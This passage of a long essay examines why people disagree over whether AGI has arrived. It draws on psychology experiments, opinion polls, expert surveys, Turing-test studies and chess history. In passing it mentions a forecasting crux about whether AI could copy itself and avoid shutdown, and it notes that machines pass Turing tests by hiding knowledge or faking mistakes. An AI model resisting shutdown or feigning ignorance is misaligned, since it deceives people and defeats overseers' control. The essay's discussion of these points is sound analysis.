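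Outside the laboratory, people choose their sides. Spamann (2024) notes that lawyers' predictions about their own cases favour their clients, but that this is hard to interpret because lawyers choose which side to work for. Similarly, people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to join an AI company, so their optimism could be a cause of their employment as well as a result. A sceptic may also have built a career on the limits of machines because those limits already seemed obvious.

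### When people distrust algorithms and when they prefer them

People can be harsher on a machine's mistakes than on a person's. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) had participants forecast outcomes such as how well students would do in a business programme. Participants could bet on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. Those who first saw how well the model performed were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. These participants had seen the model make errors, and people seemed to lose confidence in it faster than in a human who made worse ones.

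Other experiments found the opposite. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) asked people to estimate quantities such as a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise. In one experiment, participants moved about 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, but only 30% if they thought the same advice came from other people. Logg and colleagues called this algorithm appreciation.

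The two findings can be reconciled. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters also discounted the algorithm's advice more than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. Specialists who test an AI system on their own subject see its errors and compare it with themselves, which are the conditions that most encourage aversion. Appreciation is most likely among people who only hear about the system's successes. This is no reason to trust laypeople's opinions over specialists', because specialists usually know more about the errors.

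Relying on a tool is also different from considering it intelligent. People trust calculators without thinking they are AGI, and someone could accept that a system is AGI but still refuse to give it access to their medical records. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological factors underlying attitudes toward AI tools*, reviewed the reasons people resist AI and grouped them into five categories. People see AI as opaque, emotionless, rigid or too autonomous, or they prefer humans because humans belong to their own group.

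Only some of these are reasons to deny that a system is AGI. Rigidity is the most relevant, since a system that can't adapt to new circumstances lacks an ability that most definitions of AGI require. It is also the easiest to test, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against it. Emotionlessness matters if AGI must have social cognition, one of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, although a system might recognise feelings without having any. Opacity makes a claim harder to check but is weak evidence about how capable the system is. Concern about autonomy weakens the case for denial, because people who fear that a machine will act without them already credit it with considerable ability. A preference for one's own group is not evidence about what the machine can do.

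### Crediting machines with minds

The opposite error, over-attribution, is also called the ELIZA effect, after a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1966. In its best-known version, ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in the user's text, swapped pronouns such as "my" and "your", and inserted the result into a stock reply. A user who mentioned their mother would get a question about their family. If it found no keyword, it gave a neutral response such as a request to go on.

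Weizenbaum was alarmed by how seriously people took ELIZA. His secretary, who had watched him write the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He later wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The secretary's request doesn't prove that she thought ELIZA understood anything, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary. But later experiments by Clifford Nass and co-workers showed that people treat computers socially even when they know better. Participants rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if they were being polite to it, and they denied doing so.

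Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo (2007) proposed that people attribute human qualities to things more readily when they lack human company or need to predict how those things will behave. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night has a motive to believe that it understands. Human-uniqueness threat gives other people a motive to deny this. Financial gain could have a similar effect, though money plays little part in these theories.

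Modern chatbots show far more apparent signs of a mind than ELIZA did. In a survey of 300 American adults, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) found that about two-thirds thought there was at least some possibility that ChatGPT had experiences. More frequent users believed this more strongly, perhaps because using ChatGPT persuaded them or because people who already believed it used ChatGPT more. Expertise doesn't always prevent such beliefs. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine had long conversations with LaMDA, the company's language model, and became convinced that it was sentient. Google rejected the claim and fired him.

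A machine's manner can affect these judgements more than its ability. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had people hold five-minute text conversations with a human and a machine at the same time, then decide which was which. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, but only 36% without the persona. They took ELIZA for the human 23% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o, which is far more capable but had no persona.

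Overestimating an AI's abilities matters more for AGI than overestimating its consciousness, because most definitions of AGI don't mention consciousness. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of people seeing how a language model answered one question and predicting how it would do on another. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities didn't follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the tasks people chose to give them, because people trusted them with tasks they got wrong.

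People on both sides of the AGI dispute may make errors because they expect abilities that go together in people to go together in a machine. A person who can prove a hard theorem can usually also plan a simple experiment, so someone who sees Astra prove one may assume that it can plan an experiment too. Someone else who sees Astra botch the experiment may assume that the proof must have been a trick.

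Calling something over-attribution also assumes that the machine lacks what people attribute to it. Anyone could read ELIZA's program and see that it did not understand, but nobody can do that with Astra. Telling a believer that they have fallen for the ELIZA effect therefore doesn't answer their claim without separate evidence about what the system can do.

### How experts explain failed forecasts

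The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and described the work in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He also went back to experts whose forecasts had failed and asked what they now thought. Many defended their original views almost as confidently as before. Some argued that only the timing was wrong, others that the predicted event had nearly happened or that an outside shock had prevented it. Experts who had been right seldom argued that they had nearly been wrong. Experts who relied on one big idea defended failed forecasts in these ways more than those who drew on many ideas.

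Forecasts about AI can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Minsky told *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine able to read Shakespeare and grease a car was three to eight years away. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models soon answered questions about such situations correctly. The table below applies five of Tetlock's seven defences to both kinds of forecast, using invented examples.

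| Defence | After a failed forecast that AGI would come | After a failed forecast that AI could not do something |
|---|---|---|
| Only the timing was wrong | "It will be here in a few more years." | "I knew it would happen eventually, just not this soon." |
| The conditions were not met | "I assumed that investment would continue." | "I meant a model working alone, without a proof checker." |
| An outside shock intervened | "Export controls held everything up." | "Nobody could have foreseen so much spending on chips." |
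| I was almost right | "It does nearly everything a person can." | "It only just managed, after thousands of attempts." |
| It was the right mistake to make | "It was better to prepare too early than too late." | "It was better to be cautious than to spread hype." |

People who forecast AGI can use the timing defence more easily than people who forecast a limit, because they can postpone the date indefinitely. Someone who said that AI would never do something has no date to move, and has to argue that the machine didn't really do it, or did it in a way that doesn't count. For instance, a critic could say that a correct answer about the table shows knowledge of sentences and not of tables. So believers in AGI may be more likely to move dates, and doubters to change criteria, even if both are equally reluctant to admit a mistake.

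Any of these defences may be true. A forecaster who expected AGI in 2025 and saw it in 2027 would have been nearly right, and it matters whether a model had a proof checker. The defences are suspicious because people use them to excuse their own failures but not their opponents'. A forecaster can limit the timing defence by stating beforehand how late AGI could be before they would have to revise the reasoning behind the forecast.

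### Wishes or prior beliefs

Most of this evidence could also be explained by people judging new evidence by what they already believe rather than by what they want. Edwards and Smith (1996) studied how people scrutinise arguments that conflict with their prior beliefs, and such scrutiny can be rational. Ditto and Lopez's participants presumably wanted to be healthy, but they also had good reason to expect that they were. A surprising result is more likely to be a mistake than an expected one is, so it makes sense to recheck it whether or not it is welcome.

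The same applies to a test of whether a system has general intelligence. Suppose a doubter thinks there is a 10% chance that the system has it, and a believer thinks there is a 90% chance. Both accept that a sound test would pass 90% of general systems and 10% of others. Both think there is a 20% chance that the test is flawed, perhaps because its answers leaked into the training data, and that any system would pass a flawed test 90% of the time.

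The system passes. By Bayes' rule, the doubter should think there is a 56% chance that the test was flawed, while the believer should put it at 22%. They started with the same opinion of the test, and neither has been unreasonable. But both should also become more confident that the system is general, the doubter going from 10% to 28% and the believer from 90% to 97%. Prior beliefs can justify distrusting the test, but they can't justify ignoring the result altogether unless the doubter was already certain.

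People's beliefs and wishes usually agree, so their effects are hard to separate. Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011) studied future parents whose beliefs and wishes conflicted because they thought home care was better for children but planned to use day care. These participants favoured whichever research method made day care look as good as home care, so their wishes seemed to influence them more than their beliefs. In the same analysis of the larger data set from Ebersole's study, prior beliefs had more influence. Parents who already had children in day care, and so had more to justify, were no more biased than people who only planned to use it.

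Prior beliefs can't explain all of these results, though. Babcock and Loewenstein assigned roles at random, so participants playing the motorcyclist had no more reason to expect a large award than those playing the driver. Their disagreement is therefore better evidence of motivation than Ditto and Lopez's results, although the effect was much smaller when Hippel and Hoeppner tested it again. Other experiments have found that people also rate weak evidence more highly when it supports what they prefer, which is harder to defend as caution about surprising results.

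To test whether wishes or prior beliefs shape how people judge evidence for AGI, researchers would need to study people whose hopes and beliefs conflict. Some shareholders in AI companies doubt that AGI has arrived, and some people who dread it think that it has. If the doubting shareholders judged evidence for AGI more leniently than doubters with no shares, that would suggest that their wishes influenced them. If both groups were equally strict, prior beliefs would be the better explanation.

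## Surveys of what the public and experts believe

Experiments can show how people judge evidence, but measuring how many people think AGI has arrived would take opinion polls, and pollsters rarely ask the public about this. They more often ask how people feel about AI or what they expect it to do, and the answers depend heavily on the wording.

### Whether AI already thinks as well as people

YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* comes closest to asking about the present. The company polled 1,110 US adult citizens from 16 to 20 July 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and asked whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. Of those polled, 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. The margin of error is about 4 points, so "better" and "worse" are effectively tied.

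So 58% thought AI at least matches the average person. This resembles the human-median bar for AGI, except that Burnell and colleagues would apply that bar to ten separate faculties, while YouGov let people decide what counts as thinking. Opinions varied with the kind of thinking. On questions that require factual knowledge, 44% said AI is better than humans and 18% said it is worse. For complex reasoning, 33% said better and 28% worse, and for creativity, 25% said better and 37% worse.

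Answers also varied with the humans AI was compared to. The share of people who said AI thinks better than the average person was 4 points higher than the share who said it thinks worse. That gap grew to 13 points when the comparison was with Democrats and 15 points with Republicans. Nearly two-thirds of Americans identify with one of those parties, so the average person can't be very different from them. Members of each party rated the other party's intelligence harshly, which widened both gaps. Whether people think AI has reached human level therefore seems to depend on which humans they have in mind.

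More people also said that AI thinks better than they do than said that they think better than AI. This fits poorly with the idea that people generally protect their self-esteem by denying what machines can do, although someone who cares more about kindness than cleverness may not mind admitting that AI thinks better.

Heavy users of AI were more likely than people who rarely or never use it to say that it beats humans at all three kinds of question. As with Colombatto and Fleming's survey about ChatGPT, a single poll cannot show whether using AI led people to this belief or the belief led them to use AI. Following the same people over time would help, especially if some of them started using AI for a reason unrelated to their opinion of it, such as an employer's requirement.

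Views of AI also differ by party, with Republicans rating its abilities higher and Democrats worrying more. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that AI thinks better than most of the public figures YouGov named. They also use AI more and expect more good from it. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Occupation might matter more than party, since it determines what a person stands to lose, but the closest measure in these polls is education. Public First found that Americans with degrees were slightly more likely than those with only a high school education to think AI could do their job within twenty years.

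Some survey questions make it hard for respondents to say that AI has already done something. One YouGov poll avoided this by including the answer "It already is" when it asked how likely AI is to "eventually become more intelligent than people". But in November, more than two months after OpenAI had disclosed its Navier–Stokes proof, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked whether AI will solve problems that defeat the best human mathematicians. Someone who knew about the proof and someone who expected such a result in 2050 could both say yes.

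### When human-level AI will come, and whether people believe the companies

In two successive annual polls by Public First, 56% and then 55% of Americans expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s. More recent polls suggest that people find progress fast. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. In October, 64% said it was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll that Bull (2026) describes in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. But people can think AI is developing too fast because they worry about jobs or schools, without having any view about AGI.

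People's general feelings about AI have hardly changed. When YouGov (2024) asked people to choose words for their feelings, 54% chose "cautious", 49% "concerned" and 40% "skeptical". In YouGov's (2026) poll of 1,099 people from 31 March to 2 April 2026, the figures were 54%, 47% and 38%. AI improved greatly between the two polls, so these words probably don't reflect what people think it can do. "Skeptical" is especially hard to interpret, because it could mean doubting that AI is capable or doubting that it will do any good.

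Whether people agree with AI executives also depends on which claim the pollster chooses. In a poll that ran from 29 May to 1 June 2026, YouGov showed Americans statements about AI without naming the speakers. 65% agreed with a statement by Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, that AI will open up new ways of doing things that nobody can imagine today, and 54% agreed with one by Sam Altman that AI will change jobs as earlier technologies did. Leaving out the names is a good way to test whether people accept a statement, but not whether they trust the speaker. To measure trust, a pollster could attribute the same statement to an AI executive for half the sample and to a university researcher for the other half. Neither statement was about AGI having arrived, and Altman's almost implies that AI is an ordinary technology.

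People can distrust AI companies and still believe their products are powerful. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and that the share who think AI does more harm than good had risen from 31% to 39% in a year. Yet *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. Some people may distrust OpenAI because they believe it has built something powerful.

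Responses to these warnings can also depend heavily on the verb used. In late September, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In YouGov's poll of unattributed statements, only 22% agreed with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that creating an artificial superintelligence would kill every human being, whoever created it. The polls were four months apart, but their results are consistent, because a person who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe should be concerned about it and should also reject a flat prediction that it will happen.

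### What AI researchers think of current methods

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the best-known recent survey of experts in March 2025 as part of a report by 24 senior researchers (AAAI, 2025). About 20% of the 475 respondents were students. As van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), 84% thought neural networks alone would not be enough.

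News reports presented the 76% as a judgment on language models. The Decoder's headline was *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Fortune (2025) cited the survey in support of Yann LeCun, who had said that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. The survey question covered all current approaches, so most respondents were expressing a broader doubt than LeCun's.

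However, the question was about a method, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within two years from some new idea. The answers also predate the systems that people now argue about, and they don't settle whether those systems are AGI. If Astra turned out to be AGI, a respondent who had doubted scaling could say that Astra relied on new training techniques, not just scale. That might be true, or it might be one of the defences that Tetlock's experts used.

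About 67% of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, so the survey is a poor guide to what people at the leading AI companies think. Academics may know the limits of current methods better than company staff do, or be more willing to admit them. The two groups also have opposing interests in the answer, since few universities can afford to train the largest models, and a field that needs new ideas has more use for academics.

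Respondents also chose which parts of the survey to answer. Only 36%, about 170 people, answered the part reported in Brooks's chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and they may have been the ones most annoyed by hype. Of these, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI capabilities matches reality. Brooks takes this to mean that people overrate AI, but respondents who thought the public underrated AI would also have disagreed. However, 74% said that hype was driving the direction of research, which supports Brooks's reading.

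### How wording moved a forecast by 69 years

The clearest evidence of how wording affects answers comes from an older survey by the research group AI Impacts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. They asked 1,714 of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked 774 researchers about the "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about what would be possible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

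Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's answers, then averaged the curves. The average gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Their earlier surveys showed the same gap, including the 2016 survey described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Survey | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation | Gap |
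|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date given for occupations should therefore be no later than the date given for tasks.

Converting the forecasts to probabilities shows the size of the inconsistency. If we assume, for simplicity, that the chance of reaching each milestone is the same every year, a 50% chance within 24 years means about 2.8% a year for tasks, and a 50% chance within 93 years means about 0.7% a year for occupations. These rates also give roughly a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations, which fits the published forecasts quite well. At 0.7% a year, the chance of automating every occupation by 2047 is only about 16%, compared with 50% for tasks, even though the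 occupations milestone should be at least as likely.

The forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The gap between the dates for the two descriptions is more than five times as large.

The words "task" and "occupation" don't account for all of that difference. Grace and colleagues told only the first group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They asked the second group to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to think of a job that would be among the last to become automatable. Imagining a surgeon may remind people how much of a job is physical. Some respondents may also have predicted adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instructions. Grace and colleagues don't know which explanation is right.

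Researchers' forecasts varied even with the form of their answers. Some gave the year by which they expected a 50% chance of machines doing every task, and their combined forecast was 17 years away. Others gave the probability of this happening by specific years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years.

Experts can differ this much over two careful definitions, so a poll that simply asks whether AGI has arrived will be even harder to interpret. Suppose everyone agrees that Astra matches a skilled adult on most mental tasks but can't do most paid work. If 60% of them take AGI to mean the first ability and 40% the second, 60% will say AGI exists. If those proportions later reversed, the figure would fall to 40%, and newspapers would report growing doubt about AI, although nobody had changed their mind about what Astra can do.

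Carefully worded surveys can still produce wrong forecasts. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI had a proof for one of those, Navier–Stokes, within three years. Forecasting panels have made similar mistakes. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, describes a September 2025 follow-up to a large forecasting tournament. The tournament's superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI then achieved.

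### Eight weeks of argument

Surveys don't show why people disagree, or whether they would still disagree after hearing each other out. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out by having opponents work together, a method called adversarial collaboration. The question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts in the field who were concerned about the risk.

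For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Not all of even this change was due to argument, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention that AI risk had started to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4.

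Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the problem. The groups also differed little over the near future. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow a typical gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

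The groups differed much more about the long run and about how the world works. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. However, the groups' median estimates of the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

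Both groups also put the chance at about 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform people cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is close to AGI. People can therefore agree that AGI is coming and still disagree enormously about what will follow. Some sceptics added that machines would also need physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. People can use either point to deny that AGI has arrived, so some of the disagreement would probably continue after a system met the 95% bar.

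Rosenberg and colleagues studied only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so less committed people might change their views more. Adversarial collaboration has a mixed record in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participating scholars described a change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

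For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. If the same is true of AGI, a doubter may learn less from another benchmark score than from hearing that the score convinced a fellow doubter, and a believer may learn most from hearing that another believer has stopped believing.

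## What happened after earlier machine milestones

The accusation that doubters keep changing their criteria concerns behavior over decades, so a survey of opinion at one moment can't test it. Testing it requires cases in which someone said beforehand what a machine would have to do, a machine did it, and people then gave their reactions. The best-documented cases are chess, conversation and the ARC puzzles.

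### Where the idea of an AI effect comes from

Pamela McCorduck described the AI effect in her history of AI, *Machines Who Think*. She called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorbed AI's successes and left AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave a shorter version in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and credited it to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that people call a system "just computation" as soon as they understand it.

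Tesler later gave the original wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", a claim that people change their standard for intelligence. Hofstadter's version is only about what people call AI, and that label can change for reasons unrelated to intelligence. During the funding slumps known as AI winters, some researchers avoided the term because it had a bad reputation. More recently, companies have put "AI" on almost anything they sell.

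Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, list the reasons critics usually give for discounting a success: the method, such as trying out a huge number of possibilities, isn't intelligent; the intelligence belongs to the programmers; or the system fails as soon as someone modifies the task. Anyone can test the last objection, but the one about programmers is much harder to test because every machine was built by someone.

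### What Turing expected of the doubters

Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator, communicating only in writing, tries to tell a machine from a person. One of the nine objections he discussed, which he called "Heads in the Sand", was that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope that they are impossible. Turing thought that few people said this openly but that it affected most people who thought about it, especially intellectuals, because they value thinking more than others do. He didn't try to refute it, and suggested that "consolation would be more appropriate". He also doubted that people who held this objection would be interested in any criteria for whether machines can think.

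Turing was describing human-uniqueness threat decades before psychologists tested it, but he offered no evidence for it. He also had a kinder explanation for critics who said that a machine would never have a sense of humour, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought they were generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen, all of them ugly and limited to one narrow purpose. Someone who reasons this way will be wrong whenever a new kind of machine appears, and may then make the same inference about the next ability, which to an observer looks just like defending human status.

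Turing also expected that explaining how a machine could do such things would not impress the critics, who would find any mechanical method "really rather base". Brooks makes much the same complaint.

Some critics had already set a standard that no behaviour could meet. Turing quotes Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor who said in 1949 that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that other people think either. A person who now says that AGI requires consciousness may therefore be repeating an old condition, not inventing one to exclude Astra.

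Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He was predicting closure, the point at which a community stops disputing a question, and he was wrong. Americans were still divided on the question in YouGov's poll of July 2026.

### Moving the goalposts or learning about the test

When people stop treating a test as decisive after a machine passes it, they may be changing the standard to protect human status. They may also have learned that the test measured less than they thought. Abilities that occur together in people may not occur together in a machine, so a test that works well for people can mislead when given to machines, and nobody finds this out until a machine passes it.

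Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the behaviour alone which is right. It helps to know when the critic first mentioned the test's limits. Someone who said beforehand that a pass would not settle the matter hasn't changed their standard. But the earlier objection has to come from the same critic, or at least have been generally shared by the critics. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) cites a count of more than 800 separate claims and counterarguments about the Turing test, enough for anyone to find an old objection that suits a new result.

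A new criterion also needs a reason that is independent of the result. For example, the system might fail at a closely related task, or a plainly unintelligent program might be able to pass the same test. Good reasons usually imply a prediction about what the system will fail at next, which could prove the critic wrong.

Finally, a new test that most adults would fail can't be a requirement for human-level intelligence, although it may suit a definition that demands expert performance. Humans and machines should also be tested under the same conditions. If a critic insists that the machine work without instructions, the people it competes with should not get instructions either.

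A critic who does badly on all of this isn't necessarily defending human pride, because even an honest person may miss some flaws in a test until a machine exploits them.

### Chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He suggested that the programs that could would be "programs of general intelligence", and might turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry.

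IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997. It was nothing like the machine Hofstadter had imagined. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after Kasparov's victory, Ernest Davis pointed out that Deep Blue could only produce extraordinarily good moves. It could not answer questions about what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

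Hofstadter had assumed that only a general intelligence could beat everyone at chess. Once Deep Blue had won, he could conclude either that it was generally intelligent, which the bishop question rules out, or that chess doesn't require general intelligence. He had already drawn the second conclusion after Deep Blue won one game of the 1996 match, when he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

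Hofstadter admitted that he had changed his standard, which looks like moving the goalposts, but he had a good independent reason for the change. Any beginner can answer the question about the bishop, so critics were not asking Deep Blue to do something that people can't.

Hofstadter's later objection is weaker. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, an extract from a profile, quotes him as saying that Deep Blue "plays very good chess—so what?" He complained that it revealed nothing about how people play. How people think had been his main interest since he entered the field, so he didn't invent this objection in response to Deep Blue. But a machine might be intelligent without thinking as people do, so failing to explain human thought is not evidence that it lacks intelligence.

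Davis stated the limit before the 1997 match, when he wrote that even if a later program won, a reasoner able to abstract would have capacities "immeasurably beyond" one that couldn't. He had also argued that Kasparov won in 1996 through abstraction, by stepping back from the game and finding where Deep Blue was weak. The rematch undermined that argument but not his conclusion, because he had already said that a program's win wouldn't change it. His low opinion of Deep Blue therefore has to rest on the many other things the program couldn't do.

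### Conversation

People find it harder to give up conversation as a sign of intelligence than to give up chess. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) describes how European schools from the third century to the nineteenth taught, as part of introductory logic, that reason sets humans apart. That tradition closely linked speech and reason.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. People often misremember this as his criterion for passing the test, but *Who are you?* (2026) notes that it was a prediction. Researchers have also used stricter criteria, such as judges doing no better than chance or finding the machine as convincing as real people, so the date on which machines passed depends on the criterion.

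In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that judges judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games and real people to be human in 66%. They concluded that GPT-4 fell short of the human baseline. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they reported a pass, with figures of 54% and 67%. Judges in both tests talked to one partner at a time. The 2025 test used Turing's harder version, in which judges compare a person and a machine directly.

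| Test | Judges took the machine for human | Met Turing's forecast | Judges no better than chance | As convincing as real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 49.7% | Yes | Just about | No |
| GPT-4, 2024 | 54% | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5, 2025 | 73% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it played an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Without the persona, judges still identified the human only 64% of the time, which is within Turing's forecast. In a later version of the test with fifteen-minute conversations, judges chose GPT-5, using the same persona, over the real person 59% of the time.

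Bergen said afterwards that the result "forces us to rethink what it measures" and that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine is, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The same two researchers had already questioned the test, so this is less of a retreat than it sounds. In 2023 they wrote that it had "known limitations as a test of intelligence", and in 2024 they added that style and emotional manner mattered more than intelligence as people traditionally understand it.

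They also have evidence from the judges' behavior in the 2025 test. Judges made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human. A machine therefore does better by hiding what it knows, as Turing foresaw when he suggested that it would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that the test was always about average intelligence, including its mistakes. On this view, chatbots were unlikely to pass, because companies build them to be exceptional and teaching them to make ordinary human mistakes would be a serious scientific challenge. GPT-4.5 failed without a persona, which fits the argument, but it passed when given one, which suggests that the challenge was smaller than Kabbach thought, at least for short chats.

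Some people object that a machine which needs such detailed instructions hasn't really passed. Jones and Bergen answer that the human witnesses might have done as well if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. That seems right. Needing a persona does show a limit, since the models apparently could not work out for themselves how to seem human, but the human witnesses didn't face the same task.

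*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a forum post about the 2025 result, argued that nobody should say AI has passed until it meets further conditions. Critics could reasonably ask for longer conversations when the evidence came from five-minute chats. Models have now passed at fifteen minutes, so a critic who wants an hour should explain what the extra time would reveal. In the fifteen-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

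In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran the test in Finnish after registering their prediction that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail. Models are trained on less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish is very different from the formal language. In 36 games, 17 judges chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided, so the model passed. The sample is small, so the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to about two-thirds.

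After losing their bet, the two researchers recast the test as a measure of whether someone can pass as a member of a particular community. The timing looks suspicious, but sociologists had already been using the same game for this purpose for two decades. In one earlier study, Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Nobody would conclude from this that they lacked intelligence, so a machine's failure at the same game would not show that it lacked intelligence either.

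More capable language models tend to be better at imitating other models. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers had language models imitate one another and ranked them by how hard the imitations were to detect. The ranking was broadly the same as on ordinary capability leaderboards, although the game contained no set questions. This result doesn't show how good an imitator must be to count as generally intelligent.

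### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule, such as mirroring, turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Chollet kept the test puzzles secret and made each one different so that nobody could build a machine specifically for them, as IBM had for chess.

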